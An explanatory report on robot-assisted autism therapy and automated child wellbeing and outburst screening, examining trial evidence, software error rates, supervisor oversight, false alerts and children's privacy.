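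Without that correction, the girl would hear that she was wrong just after getting it right, which matters a good deal because the method teaches through feedback. After a third failed attempt, the therapist would step in with a prompt, and the girl's low score would keep her at the same level of difficulty. The opposite mistake is also possible: a boy who happens to glance at a colourful picture could be praised for a skill he has not learned.

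The girl's case is harder than it sounds because the supervisor, who corrects the software, sits behind her and cannot see her eyes directly. The supervisor has to rely on the turn of the girl's head, the screen or the colleague at the side of the table, even though this exercise depends on the child's eyes more than any other.

Judging turn-taking needs less guesswork, because a touchscreen can detect a touch far more reliably than a camera can detect a glance. The child and NAO take turns moving pictures on the touchscreen, and the child gets a good rating for not touching it during NAO's move. But NAO would also praise a child for waiting if he left the screen alone only because he had lost interest.

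### How often the software was wrong

Cao and colleagues give one accuracy figure, 63.71%, for how often the software recognised facial expressions, sorted into six emotions, in real-life conditions. They found the emotions hard to separate because children tended to show several at once. Billing and colleagues later left expressions out of the public dataset because the readings were not reliable enough. Cai, Fang and colleagues examined the sensing system separately in *Sensing-enhanced Therapy System for Assessing Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders*. Even an accurate gaze estimate can lead to a wrong judgement if the child looks at the right picture just after the time limit.

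Neither Cao and colleagues nor Billing and colleagues report how often supervisors had to change the robot's response, which would be a more useful figure. The project could probably have counted these changes, because the system logged its own operation and was connected to the supervisor's screen. If supervisors corrected one response in three, they were close to operating the robot by hand, whereas a rate of one in fifty would mean that the software was nearly ready to work alone or that the supervisors were missing its mistakes.

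The project also left one of the riskiest decisions to the therapist. Cao and colleagues describe a robot that pauses the script when a child loses interest and looks for a way to re-engage the child. According to DREAM's technical report *D6.3 Deliberative Subsystem* (2019), the therapist suggested how to do this in the version then in use, and having the robot learn to suggest it was still a research goal.

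### Robot therapy against human therapy

The team first tried the exercises on 11 children aged three to five, with an operator controlling NAO remotely. The children did at least as well with the robot as with a person in turn-taking, and about equally well in joint attention. The robot did not improve their imitation, though most of them could already imitate well.

For the main trial, the researchers recruited 76 children aged 3 to 6 in Romania and randomly assigned the 70 who met the criteria to NAO or a human partner. Nine dropped out after the first assessment, some because they already had the skills. That left the 61 children in the published recordings, 30 with the robot and 31 with a person. Both groups followed the same scripts for eight sessions of therapy, with an assessment before and after. Only 41 children completed everything, and the others averaged 4.5 sessions.

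Cao and colleagues published early results from 27 children, 21 of whom had finished. Both groups improved at imitation and turn-taking but not at joint attention, and the groups did not differ significantly. Autism symptom scores also fell in both groups, but the tests of this covered only 11 children. The researchers concluded that the robot could match human therapy, which was premature because the trial was too small. With about 13 children in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a difference of roughly 1.1 standard deviations or more, so the robot could have been considerably worse without the trial showing it.

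The final results are stronger. *Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (David, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) reports equivalent outcomes for 69 children, as well as a second trial of a simpler robot system. The first trial was registered as an equivalence trial, according to the registry entry reproduced by MedPath. This kind of trial has to show that any difference in outcomes is smaller than a limit set in advance, below which a difference is considered too small to matter.

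| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 69, average age 4.4 | 63, average age 5.9 |
| Sessions | 12, twice a week | 5 |
| Who chose the robot's actions | Software, under a supervisor | A therapist, using a tablet |
| Skills afterwards | Equivalent to conventional therapy | Equivalent to standard treatment |
| Reported advantage of the robot | More engagement | Better imitation when facing the robot |

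The first trial defined engagement as smiling and eye contact, according to The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026). The children looked at NAO and seemed to like it, but they did not learn more from it.

Matching human therapy is good news only if the human therapy worked, and the researchers cautioned that they had no group without therapy. Four-year-olds develop quickly, and both groups practised the skills they were tested on. *Artificial intelligence, autism care, and health equity*, a 2026 review, counts the two trials among the more rigorous in the field but urges caution because they showed equivalence, not superiority. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, a meta-analysis from the same year, pooled five other studies of social and communication skills with 151 autistic children. The average effect favoured robots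 by 0.45 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 1.42, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate disadvantage to a very large benefit.

The second trial is harder to interpret. *DREAM Lite* (Mazel and Matu, 2021) describes a plan in which some children would have the robot and the others would wait two weeks for it while continuing their usual special education. Only three of the five planned sessions were therapy, about 90 minutes in total, and the other two were assessments. If the published trial followed this plan, "equivalent" means that adding the robot to a child's usual routine made no measurable difference to these outcomes.

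Neither result is strong evidence of how well the software understood children. In the first trial, a supervisor was there to correct its mistakes before they reached the child. In the second, the team had removed the external cameras because it did not consider them feasible in schools, and a therapist interpreted the child's behaviour.

### What a supervisor can catch

The published descriptions differ on how the supervisor's control worked. Esteban and colleagues write that the supervisor could override actions before the robot carried them out. Billing and colleagues say that the robot followed the script automatically and the supervisor adjusted its responses if necessary. A distracted supervisor would leave a robot standing still if it needs approval for each action, but would fail to stop its mistakes if it acts unless someone objects.

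Waiting for approval also delays the robot's feedback. The exercises rely on feedback that comes soon after the child's behaviour, and a girl who hears "well done" five seconds late may already be looking at something else. A short approval window keeps the feedback useful but gives the supervisor little time to decide whether the girl really looked at the picture.

A supervisor has to watch every response even when the software improves. Suppose the software judges 100 responses and gets 90 right. The supervisor has to watch all 100 to find the ten mistakes, and if she catches eight, two reach the child. An improved version gets 98 right, but long stretches without a mistake make her less alert, and she catches only one of the two. The software makes a fifth as many mistakes, but the number that reach the child falls only by half. These numbers are invented, but any system that relies on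 someone to catch rare errors has this problem.

The therapist may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. If she can't see the girl's eyes and reads on the screen that the girl failed, she has little reason to object. Cao and colleagues did not test whether this happened, but they interviewed four therapists who had worked with the system for about six months. The therapists asked for more accurate recognition, among other things, so they had noticed at least some of the mistakes, which is mildly reassuring. Researchers could measure deference without involving a child by replaying recorded sessions to therapists, inserting deliberately wrong proposals and counting how many the therapists accept.

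The same four therapists said that automatic detection of behaviour reduced their burden. On five-point scales they rated the system 4.2 for ease of use and 3.6 for satisfaction, and they wanted it to be technically simpler. Using the robot did not reduce the number of staff in the trial. Each child had a therapist at the table and a second adult, who was a supervisor in the robot group and a human partner in the other group.

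### The cost of doing it by hand

Even though supervision is this fallible, DREAM's researchers had reasons for not wanting the therapist to choose the robot's every action. Remote control usually takes an extra person, who also has to understand the therapy. The robot keeps no record of how the child performed, so someone has to go through the video afterwards. Stolarz, Mitrevski and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning-based personalisation of robot behaviour for robot-assisted therapy* that working the robot also divides the therapist's attention. A distracted therapist can misread a child too, and under remote control there is no software to suggest a different reading.

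DREAM's simplified version avoided the largest of these burdens. With the tablet, one therapist could run the robot and attend to the child, and might not need an assistant. The robot needed fewer adults even though it could decide much less on its own. Keeping records still took work, since in Mazel and Matu's study an outside observer scored each session and an experienced supervisor checked the scores against video.

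Therapy with a manually controlled robot can also have good results. In *Sally and… Cozmo?*, Ghiglino, Floris and colleagues (2025) had therapists operate a small toy robot to teach 14 autistic children that other people can hold false beliefs. The children improved more with the robot than with standard therapy alone, on tests of both emotion recognition and understanding other minds. The study was a small pilot and did not compare manual control with supervised autonomy.

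Fully autonomous robots are also rare outside autism therapy. *Social robots in cognitive and speech rehabilitation for children with cerebral palsy*, a 2025 review, classed ten interventions as therapist-led and nine as mixed. Only two were fully autonomous or did not specify who was in control.

For now, the tablet seems better for exercises that depend on reading a child's face or gaze. Supervised autonomy makes more sense where the robot can reliably check a response, such as a touch on a screen, and the therapist can use the time saved to watch the child.

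### Robots that learn from being corrected

The DREAM researchers hoped to reduce the therapist's work over time. With a method called SPARC, the robot learns from the actions a therapist selects and makes better suggestions in similar situations later. The therapist would correct it often at first and then less and less. During the main trial, however, the researchers kept the robot's responses fixed so that every child got the same treatment. The trial therefore provides no evidence that corrections would have become less frequent.

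Deferring to the software does more harm when the software learns from its supervisor. If it treats every unchallenged proposal as a good one, a mistake that the supervisor overlooks becomes an example to follow. If she had let "try again" pass when the girl moved only her eyes, the robot would be a little more likely to say it to the next child who did the same.

Stolarz and colleagues compared two ways for a robot to learn. A robot learning from feedback tries actions and favours those followed by higher engagement and better performance. When it learns from guidance, a supervisor also corrects its choices before it acts. Their robot played a memory game in which it named three, five or seven emotions and the player repeated the sequence on a tablet. The robot learned how difficult to make the game and what kind of encouragement to give.

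The researchers trained the robot on simulated players, built from recordings of earlier sessions, to spare real people much of the trial and error. They then tested it with six adults. Guidance seemed to produce the most suitable behaviour, though the researchers say a large study would have to confirm this. They planned to work with autistic children later.

A robot can learn the wrong behaviour with either method. Stolarz and colleagues note that a robot guided by a supervisor can pick up the supervisor's errors, and suggest that learning directly from the user reduces this risk. But their robot estimated engagement from its camera, so if a needless prompt made a thinking child look up, the robot could count the prompt as a success and learn to repeat it.

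Other developers are letting robots make more of the decisions. Agencia SINC's *Crean un robot con inteligencia emocional para terapias de niños con autismo* describes a low-cost "co-therapist" from CSIC, Spain's national research council, that interprets children's tone of voice and gestures. It decides what to do and expresses emotions autonomously, and has begun its first tests in Madrid. A therapist in the room could step in after such a robot made a mistake, but DREAM's supervisors were supposed to be able to prevent the mistake.

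That kind of check is easiest when the robot chooses from a short list of actions, as NAO did. If a robot wrote its own sentences with a language model, the supervisor would have to read each one before the robot spoke it, while watching the child.

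## Screening for distress and warning of aggression

If software wrongly reports that a child may be depressed or is about to hit someone, the child may be referred or held down by adults, or the parents may get an alarming phone call. These consequences are more serious than those of a wrong "try again", which DREAM's supervisor could stop before the child heard it. Researchers at the University of Cambridge are working towards automatic reports of low wellbeing, using a robot that asks children about their moods. A team in the United States has tried to predict outbursts by autistic young people in psychiatric hospitals, using a wristband they wear.

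### A robot that asks about feelings

Abbasi, Spitale and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing Children's Responses from Multiple Modalities During Robot-Assisted Assessment of Mental Wellbeing*, describe sessions with the robot NAO for 41 children aged 8 to 13. Each child sat alone with the robot for 30 to 45 minutes while a parent and the researchers watched through a one-way mirror. NAO followed a fixed script, first asking for a happy memory and a sad one. It then read out the Short Moods and Feelings Questionnaire (SMFQ), 13 statements about the past two weeks that the child rates from 0 to 2. Next it showed three pictures of animals and asked for a story about each. Finally it read out 25 statements about anxiety, panic and low mood from the Revised Children's Anxiety and Depression Scale (RCADS), each rated from 0 (never) to 3 (always).

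Children usually answer these questionnaires on paper or on a screen, according to *Robotising Psychometrics* (2024). In the Cambridge study, each child and a parent had answered the RCADS questions online, from less than two hours to more than three weeks before the visit.

The researchers sorted the children into three groups by SMFQ score (higher scores mean more problems) and checked which set of RCADS answers best distinguished the groups. The answers given to the robot separated the low group from the high group on anxiety, panic, low mood and the total score. The children's online answers separated them only on anxiety and the total score, and the parents' answers did not separate them on any measure. The researchers concluded that the robot was the most effective way to identify wellbeing concerns. *Can Robots Help in the Evaluation of Mental Wellbeing in Children?*, which covered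 the first 28 children, had already reported results in the robot's favour, and the University of Cambridge announced in 2022 that robots "can be better at detecting mental wellbeing issues in children".

### Why the robot seemed to do better

The robot in this study only read questions aloud for the children to answer, so the result concerns what children say about themselves rather than what software can infer about them.

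The average RCADS totals, out of 75, don't show that children reported more problems to a robot, as they might have done if they were franker with it.

| Group by SMFQ score | Children | Total when the robot asked | Child's total online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0 to 2) | 16 | 7.3 | 9.4 |
| Middle (3 or 4) | 12 | 12.8 | 16.1 |
| High (5 or more) | 13 | 21.9 | 18.3 |
| All children | 41 | 13.5 | 14.2 |

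Overall, the children reported slightly fewer problems to the robot. Only the high group reported more, and the difference was not statistically significant in any group. The University of Cambridge suggests that the robot may have let children with problems reveal their true feelings, while children without problems answered it more positively.

The way the researchers formed the groups could produce the same pattern even if children were equally frank with the robot and online. They grouped the children by their SMFQ answers, which NAO collected in the same session as the RCADS answers. A girl who had quarrelled with a friend that morning might answer both questionnaires gloomily, and her SMFQ answers would put her in the high group. Her online answers, from a calmer day two weeks earlier, would fit that group less well. Some of the robot's advantage may therefore come from comparing two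 parts of one conversation. Abbasi and colleagues acknowledge the difference in timing and plan to give all the questionnaires together in future.

Another problem with the comparison with parents is that it uses the child's own SMFQ answers as the standard. SMFQ scores correlated with the RCADS total at 0.67 when the robot asked the RCADS questions, 0.51 when the child answered them online and only 0.16 when a parent answered them. A parent who judged the child correctly but disagreed with the child's answers would therefore count as wrong.

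The paper's description of the children in the high group as "highly likely to receive a diagnosis" is also doubtful, because five points out of 26 were enough to enter the group and the study had excluded children with a known psychological condition.

In *A Longitudinal Study of Child Wellbeing Assessment via Online Interactions* (Abbasi, Laban and colleagues, 2024), 40 other children talked to NAO three times by video call, at least a week apart. These children did report more symptoms to the robot. Their average RCADS total was 12.6 with the robot, compared with 11.2 in their own earlier answers and 9.1 in their parents' answers. The children's two scores differ by only about a seventh of a standard deviation.

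This study also allows a fairer test, because the researchers formed the groups from SMFQ answers in the first session and the robot repeated the RCADS questions in later sessions. The robot's questions distinguished between the groups for both girls and boys in the first session, but only for boys in the second. With 20 girls in three groups, that could be chance, or part of the robot's apparent accuracy may fade within a week or so.

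To find out whether children tell a robot more of the truth than they tell a person or a tablet, researchers would have to randomly assign them to one of the three on the same day. They would then compare the children's answers with the judgement of a clinician who had not seen those answers, but the Cambridge studies had no such clinician.

Some evidence from elsewhere suggests that children disclose more to robots. Abbasi and colleagues cite an experiment with 60 children, who were significantly more likely to tell a robot than a human interviewer that pupils at their school got teased about their looks. This is useful if the reports are true, but a higher rate of reporting doesn't show that they are.

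Children can also withhold things from a robot. In the Cambridge laboratory, eight children told NAO that nothing sad had happened recently and four gave no real answer. Abbasi, Spitale and colleagues (2023) found in *Humanoid Robots for Wellbeing Assessment in Children* that 33 of 37 children felt some anxiety towards the robot. The anxiety was mostly mild, with a median score of 21 on a scale from 11 to 66.

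### What software inferred from voices, faces and stories

The Cambridge group eventually aims to build software that assesses wellbeing automatically. *Computational Audio Modelling for Robot-Assisted Assessment of Children's Mental Wellbeing* describes a first attempt, using recordings of 26 children telling NAO stories about the pictures. The researchers split the children at the median SMFQ score and tried eight machine-learning techniques on the sound of their voices. They concluded that speech features were reliable but might not be enough on their own. A split at the median labels about half of any group as having "lower wellbeing", even if all the children are well.

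In the study of 41 children, the researchers compared the groups' faces and voices but did not build a detector. Some of the differences they found would mislead a simple detector. While recalling a sad memory, children in the high group raised their cheeks and lip corners more than those in the middle group. These movements make a smile, so software that treats smiles as a sign of happiness would have rated the children with more reported problems as happier. The high group also spoke at a higher pitch than the low group in several tasks, whereas the paper cites research that found a lower pitch in depressed adults. A detector trained on adults might therefore look for the wrong change.

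The differences between girls and boys were even less settled. In the SMFQ task, eight voice features differed between the groups of girls but none between the groups of boys. The paper concludes that girls with likely problems are more expressive than boys with likely problems, and that among children without problems, boys are more expressive. But the high groups included only five girls and five boys, and the researchers tested 34 facial measures across several tasks. Even if no measure differed, 34 tests at the usual threshold would produce one or two significant results on average. The abstract also says that children with fewer problems were more expressive, although most of the group differences in the results were in the opposite direction.

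Abbasi, Dogan and colleagues (2025), in *Robot-Led Vision Language Model Wellbeing Assessment of Children*, tested a model that processes both pictures and text. They gave it the pictures and transcripts of 36 children's stories and had it mark which items on a psychologist's checklist applied to each story. One item is whether the child leaves figures or objects out of the story, which can count as a sign of "repression and denial".

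| | Psychologist: applies | Psychologist: does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Model: applies | 71 | 230 |
| Model: does not apply | 187 | 5,588 |

The model found 71 of the 258 items the psychologist had marked, a recall of 28%. Of its 301 positive answers, 24% were correct. It agreed with the psychologist on 93% of all items (kappa 0.22), but a program that always answered "does not apply" would have agreed on 96%.

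Among items that did not apply to the child, the model wrongly marked 4.6% for girls and 3.4% for boys, while recall was nearly the same for both. Adding the child's gender to the instructions hardly changed its answers, so the researchers suggest that the difference may come from the stories, since girls may tell more expressive ones. The significance test treats thousands of answers as independent although they come from only 36 children, so the evidence for a difference is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.02 implies.

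The researchers chose a small model that they could run on their own computers, which kept the children's stories private. Current models are far more capable and might match the psychologist's scores much more often, but that alone would not make them useful for screening. In the study of 41 children, the psychologist's own checklist scores did not differ significantly between the low, middle and high groups on any picture, so even a model that copied the psychologist perfectly would have failed to pick out the children who reported the most problems.

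### A thousand pupils

None of these results shows how accurately software could identify a child in difficulty. Suppose a future system is fairly good at it, with 80% sensitivity (another word for recall) and 80% specificity (the share of children without difficulties that it correctly does not flag). Suppose also that a school uses it on 1,000 pupils, 100 of whom are in difficulty.

correct alerts: 0.80 × 100 = 80

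false alerts: 0.20 × 900 = 180

The school receives 260 alerts, and 69% of them are wrong. The system also misses 20 pupils who need help. Most alerts are false because pupils who don't need help outnumber those who do by nine to one.

| In difficulty, of 1,000 | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct alerts | False alerts | Missed | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80% | 80% | 160 | 160 | 40 | 50% |
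| 100 | 80% | 80% | 80 | 180 | 20 | 31% |
| 20 | 80% | 80% | 16 | 196 | 4 | 8% |
| 100 | 80% | 95% | 80 | 45 | 20 | 64% |

The top row is close to the official UK estimate, cited by Abbasi and colleagues, that 20.3% of children aged 8 to 16 probably had a mental disorder in 2023. For anything rarer, such as a risk of suicide, almost every alert would be false unless specificity were very high.

Repeated screening produces more false alerts. If the school tests everyone once a term and the errors are independent, a pupil without difficulties has a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of having no alert in three terms. About 440 of the 900 would have at least one false alert by the summer. In practice, the screening would probably misjudge the same children repeatedly, perhaps those who speak or move unusually. Fewer pupils would then receive a false alert, but some would receive one every term.

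A false alert may do little harm if it leads to a friendly ten-minute chat. But if all 260 pupils were sent to specialists, the 180 without difficulties would lengthen the queue for the 80 who need help. Abbasi and colleagues report that British services rejected over a quarter of children's referrals in 2018–2019 and that the average wait for treatment was about 56 days.

### Predicting outbursts from a wristband

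A wristband is useful for autistic children who speak little, mainly because they don't have to answer questions. *Beyond the Outburst*, a 2026 review of irritability in autistic adults, cites evidence that autistic children's bodily arousal may not match what they express, so they can be very distressed without anyone noticing.

For *Wearable Biosensing to Predict Imminent Aggressive Behavior in Psychiatric Inpatient Youths*, Imbiriba, Demirkaya and colleagues (2023) enrolled 86 autistic patients at four American hospitals. Eight could not wear the study's wristband, often because of sensitivity to touch, and eight went home before researchers could observe them. The remaining 70 were 5 to 19 years old, 62 of them male, and nearly half spoke little or not at all. The wristband recorded pulse, sweat response and movement during 497 hours of ordinary life on the wards, while research staff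 logged each outburst on a phone app.

The staff logged 6,665 episodes, all of which the paper calls aggressive behaviour. About 60% were self-injury, 31% were tantrums or meltdowns, and only 9% were aggression towards other people. "Warning of aggression" is therefore a misleading name for most of what the model learned to predict.

Every 15 seconds, the model used up to three minutes of past data to estimate whether an episode would occur within a set period of up to three minutes. News reports of a prediction "three minutes ahead" can mislead, because an episode that began ten seconds after the prediction also counted. The table shows the AUROC of logistic regression, the most consistent method, for the three-minute period.

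| Tested on | Including moments within an episode | Excluding them |
|---|---|---|
| The last fifth of each session, same patients | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Patients not used in training | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The right-hand column is closer to what a nurse would need, because a warning is useful only before an outburst starts. In both columns, the model also received information about earlier episodes, including how long ago the last one was. To get the same performance, a ward would need someone to keep logging episodes.

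An earlier study of 20 patients found that models trained on one person predicted aggression within the next minute better than a general model did, with an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.71. In the larger study, personal models did poorly when tested on new sessions, perhaps because each had too little data. *Approaches for Predicting the Occurrence of Challenging Behaviors in Individuals with Autism*, a 2025 review, also lists a study of five children in which a model reached 99% accuracy, though that figure means little if outbursts were rare.

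#### How many warnings would be false

Imbiriba and colleagues do not give a false-alarm rate in the main paper. They say clinicians and caregivers would have to help decide how many false alarms to accept to catch more episodes. As a rough illustration, an AUROC of 0.80 is compatible with 72% sensitivity and 72% specificity.

Suppose a boy has one brief outburst an hour. The model makes 240 estimates in that hour, 12 of them in the three minutes before the outburst.

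correct warnings: 0.72 × 12 ≈ 9

false warnings: 0.28 × 228 ≈ 64

About seven in eight warnings would be false. Many would come in runs, so the nurse might notice about a dozen separate alarms instead of 64. For a patient with an outburst every few minutes, a much larger share would be correct, but staff would have little need for a wristband to predict the next one. The study included such patients, one of whom self-injured 1,318 times during the observations, compared with a median of two.

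The signals can also be ambiguous, because a child's pulse and sweat response may rise in pleasant anticipation as well as in distress. *Using Wearables in Mental Health Care for Children and Adolescents*, a 2026 review, summarises a study of 60 autistic children in which more frequent peaks in the sweat response went with better mood and more responsiveness, while larger peaks went with less adaptive behaviour.

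### Calming a child or restraining him

Imbiriba and colleagues ran their models on recordings, so no nurse received a warning. A more recent paper, *Wearable Biosensors in Youth With Autism With High Behavioral Acuity* (2025), describes a flexible way to help 77 young inpatients get used to the band, and stresses the importance of nonverbal signs that a patient agrees to take part.

The case for warnings is serious. Hospital staff get hurt, and families told researchers they kept autistic children away from places where an outburst might happen. If a nurse knew that a boy was close to an outburst, she could turn off the television, drop the demand she had just made, or offer him a quiet room. This might prevent him from hitting his head.

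The same warning could make things worse. A nurse who reads "aggression likely" may call two colleagues, who stand around the boy, take away the toy he could throw and tell him to sit down. This would make him more anxious if he was anxious already, and could upset him even if the warning was false and he had been playing calmly. If he then pushes one of the adults and they restrain him, the log will show a correct prediction, even though their response may have provoked him.

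If the quiet room calms a patient, no outburst follows and the warning looks like a false alarm in the log. A hospital that judged the system by its log would therefore think it more accurate when staff provoked outbursts than when they prevented them. A randomised trial like the one suggested for Kiwi's prompts could hide half of the warnings from staff and compare injuries, restraints and the time patients spent in distress.

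The wording of the warning may matter as much as its accuracy. "He may be getting upset" suggests helping the boy, while "aggression likely" suggests protecting others from him. The wording could affect Black children more than others, because the prospective teachers described earlier were quicker to see anger in their faces. Only five of the 70 patients were Black, too few to show much about the warning's accuracy for Black children. A hospital could also let staff restrain a patient only for what he is actually doing, not because of a warning alone.

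### After an alert

The Cambridge group proposes that the robot flag important observations for mental health practitioners, who would make any diagnosis. That is sensible, but with 260 alerts in a school, someone has to decide which ones to pass on.

The best person to check an alert from a school screening is probably a trained member of staff who knows the pupil, such as a counsellor. The counsellor should see what the alert is based on, because she can ask the pupil about "He answered 'true' to feeling lonely" but not about "risk score 0.81". She should also talk to the pupil before deciding, since reading the score first may incline her to agree with it. If this check also had 80% sensitivity and specificity, and its errors were independent of the software's, it would leave 64 correct alerts and 36 false ones. It would remove four fifths of the false alerts but also dismiss 16 pupils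 who needed help.

#### What the child should know

Abbasi, a researcher on the Cambridge studies, said of the robot in the 2022 announcement that children may feel "they won't get into trouble if they share secrets with it". But what the children told the robot was not private. In the laboratory, a parent watched from the next room. In the online study, research staff monitored every session, and parents could contact them to discuss their child's answers. The researchers told the children about the recording and reminded them that they could stop at any time.

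Before children start, the school should tell them who will hear their answers and that an adult will act if someone may be in danger. Some children will then say less, and a few may hide something serious. However, a child who confides in a robot and later finds out that the head teacher knows may not confide in anyone again. After an alert, the counsellor can tell the child that the computer may have made a mistake and ask how things are going, but she should not tell a nine-year-old that a program has flagged him as depressed.

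A non-verbal child cannot follow such an explanation, so staff have to watch how the child reacts to the equipment. A girl who keeps pulling off the wristband is refusing it, even if her parents have signed the consent form.

#### Removing a wrong record

A false alert can stay on record after a conversation has disproved it. It may already be in the school's file, an e-mail to the parents, the supplier's database and the training data for the next model. The supplier can argue that the record is accurate because the software did produce that score on that day.

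It would be safer to keep unchecked alerts out of a child's permanent file. The school could hold them in a temporary log that only the person checking them can see, and delete each one after the check. The file would then contain the counsellor's conclusion, if there was anything to record. Anyone who had received a false alert would get a correction, and the supplier would delete its copy or relabel it as an error. The school should still count false alerts, without names, so that it knows how often the system is wrong. Hospitals should be equally careful, because a note such as "Restrained after a warning of aggression" can stay on a boy's record when he moves to his next placement, even if he was calm when the warning came.

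#### When a child reports abuse

Suppose NAO asks a girl for a sad memory and she answers that her stepfather hits her. Following the script from the online study, the robot would ask her to draw the memory and then go on to the mood questionnaire. In that study a researcher was listening and could have stepped in, but an unattended robot would continue with the script.

The girl said this directly, so no system had to infer it from her voice or face. Her words should go to a person in full, without a model first estimating whether they are serious enough. The language model in the Cambridge test missed 72% of what the psychologist marked, and even a much better one would miss some disclosures if it decided which ones to forward. So an adult with child-protection training should be listening, or at least be close enough to come at once. The robot should tell the girl that it is getting someone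 who can help and leave any further questions to that person, because a badly worded question could influence her account. The school should keep her exact words. It should not automatically notify her parents, as it might after an ordinary alert, because the message could reach the man she has accused.

Many of the patients in the wristband study could not have told anyone about abuse. If the wristband's warnings about a boy begin whenever a particular nurse comes on duty, he may be afraid of her. Anyone reviewing the warnings should therefore check who was with him and what had just happened, as well as what he did next.

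## When engagement is taken for benefit: a trial of removing the robot

Even software that measured engagement perfectly could mislead a family that took engagement for progress. A boy may play happily with a robot every afternoon and still ignore his sister. In the DREAM trial, children were more engaged with the robot than with a human partner but learned no more from it. Therapists usually hope for transfer, meaning that the child uses with people a skill he practised with the robot. Educators in England describe the robot as a "stepping stone" in *Educators' Views on Using Humanoid Robots With Autistic Learners*. Staff introduce it carefully, the child practises with it, and staff then help the child use the new skill with people.

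Many studies stop measuring before that last stage. In their 2021 study of 11 children, Rakhymbayeva and colleagues called engagement "the key indicator" of the quality of interaction and measured it while the children were with the NAO robot.

### Putting Qrobot in the cupboard

Meng and five colleagues looked for transfer by taking a robot away. Qrobot, a penguin-shaped commercial desktop robot, responds to spoken commands, tells stories, runs quizzes and asks children to name the feelings in pictures. The trial involved 40 autistic children aged 5 to 9 who had used Qrobot for up to three months. The researchers randomly assigned 20 to keep using it as usual. The parents or guardians of the other 20 put the robot out of sight and reach for eight weeks.

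Guardians filled in questionnaires about their child's social motivation (how far the child seeks and enjoys company), empathy and anxiety. The children answered questions about their own anxiety and took a test in which they inferred feelings from photographs of people's eyes. At the end, 19 children who had kept the robot and 18 who had had it taken away had usable results.

| Measure | Who answered | Kept the robot, start to end | Lost the robot, start to end | Final difference in standard deviations (95% interval) |
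|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social motivation | Guardian | 35.1 to 30.2 | 32.8 to 41.2 | 1.75 in favour of removal (0.99 to 2.51) |
| Feelings in photographs | Child | 13.8 to 13.3 | 13.8 to 16.6 | 1.08 in favour of removal (0.39 to 1.77) |
| Empathy | Guardian | 37.4 to 34.9 | 34.8 to 40.6 | 0.90 in favour of removal (0.22 to 1.57) |
| Anxiety | Guardian | 37.8 to 32.6 | 40.4 to 40.2 | 0.92 in favour of keeping it (0.24 to 1.59) |
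| Anxiety and low mood | Child | 64.0 to 40.2 | 69.2 to 68.8 | 2.30 in favour of keeping it (1.47 to 3.13) |

The children who kept Qrobot became less anxious, while those who lost it improved on all three measures that concern other people. According to *Beyond Usability*, a second report on the trial (Meng, Long and colleagues, 2026), the researchers had expected the children who kept the robot to do better on those measures too.

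The interviews with guardians fit the scores. One mother whose son kept the robot said he now calmed down in about twenty minutes, when he used to scream for over half an hour. Another said her son was very close to Qrobot and spent a lot of time with it every day, but when guests came he took it into a corner and did not greet them. A father said his child could answer the robot's questions about emotions but often seemed confused or indifferent when his little sister cried.

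Among the families without the robot, one boy asked for it a few times and adapted after about a week. Another began bringing his mother a picture book in the third week and asking her to read. A girl fetched her own blanket and covered her mother, who had a headache.

The researchers suggest that a predictable robot calms children but gives them less reason to practise with people, who are harder to predict. They call this a "comfort trap" and present it as a hypothesis.

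The evidence for the children's engagement in this trial comes from their guardians' accounts and a usability questionnaire, on which the children gave Qrobot an average of 98 out of 100. No software judged their engagement. The guardians' accounts are more convincing, because the questionnaire asks, for example, whether the system's functions are well integrated, and a near-perfect score from young children on such questions means little.

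### Did removing the robot help?

Every child had used Qrobot before the trial, so the trial compares stopping with continuing. It cannot show whether the children would have been better off if they had never used a robot. Qrobot may have been holding them back. But they may also have learned something from it and begun to use it with people once the robot was gone. In that case Qrobot was useful at first, and the lesson for parents is to put it away in time. A third group that had never used a robot would help to separate these explanations.

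The anxiety results are puzzling. The children who kept Qrobot continued using it as before, yet their self-reported anxiety scores fell by 37% in eight weeks. The children who lost the robot became no more anxious, although their scores should have risen if it had been keeping them calm. Perhaps the effect builds up slowly and lasts after the robot is gone. The children's answers may also be unreliable, since researchers had to read the questions aloud to all the five- and six-year-olds, and a guardian could be in the room.

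Guardians knew whether their child still had the robot. A mother who has hidden it for a study of social skills may watch more closely for signs that her son wants company. The photograph test is better evidence because researchers scored the children's own answers, though the paper doesn't say whether the scorers knew each child's group. But a child who can name a feeling in a photograph may not comfort a crying sister.

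Parents may also have spent more time with their children once the robot was gone. Of the 18 guardians in the removal group, 11 described more shared activities, such as reading and outdoor play, and nine reported more television or tablet time. If the extra company helped, rather than the robot's absence, a family could provide it and keep the robot. A trial could test this by asking a random half of the families in each group to play with their child for an extra half hour a day.

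Usage logs would also have helped show whether the heaviest users made the least social progress, as would be expected if time with the robot replaces time with people. The researchers had no logs from Qrobot, so they relied on guardians' reports that 16 of the 19 children used the robot daily or almost daily. At the start, the children who lost the robot had a longer recorded history of autism than the other group (21 months on average, against 15), but adjusting for this barely changed the results.

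More awkwardly, the two reports disagree. Meng and colleagues write that 40 of 44 children finished, 21 of them in the removal group. They give that group's final score for social motivation as 37.2, while the other report gives 41.2. The lower score would reduce the difference between the groups from 1.75 to about 1.3 standard deviations. The test statistic they print beside it is consistent with a group of 18, not 21. They also cite a scale of motivation in sport as the source of the social motivation questionnaire. These may all be slips, but they affect the largest social result.

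The trial is reasonable evidence that a child can love a robot, and perhaps grow calmer with it, without getting better at being with people. It is much weaker evidence that removing the robot makes a child more sociable.

### Half an hour a day with a parent

In an earlier study at Yale University, children's social skills with people improved while they were using a robot. Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues (2018), in *Improving social skills in children with ASD*, put the tabletop robot Jibo in the homes of 12 autistic children aged 6 to 12 for a month. The robot ran one session of up to 30 minutes each day, with a caregiver beside the child. It worked without an operator and adjusted the games to the child's answers.

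The robot and games were designed to keep directing the child towards the caregiver. Jibo looked at the child, then at the screen, then at the caregiver, to encourage the child to follow its gaze. In one game the child built a rocket on the screen while the caregiver looked away, and then had to explain to the caregiver how to build the same one.

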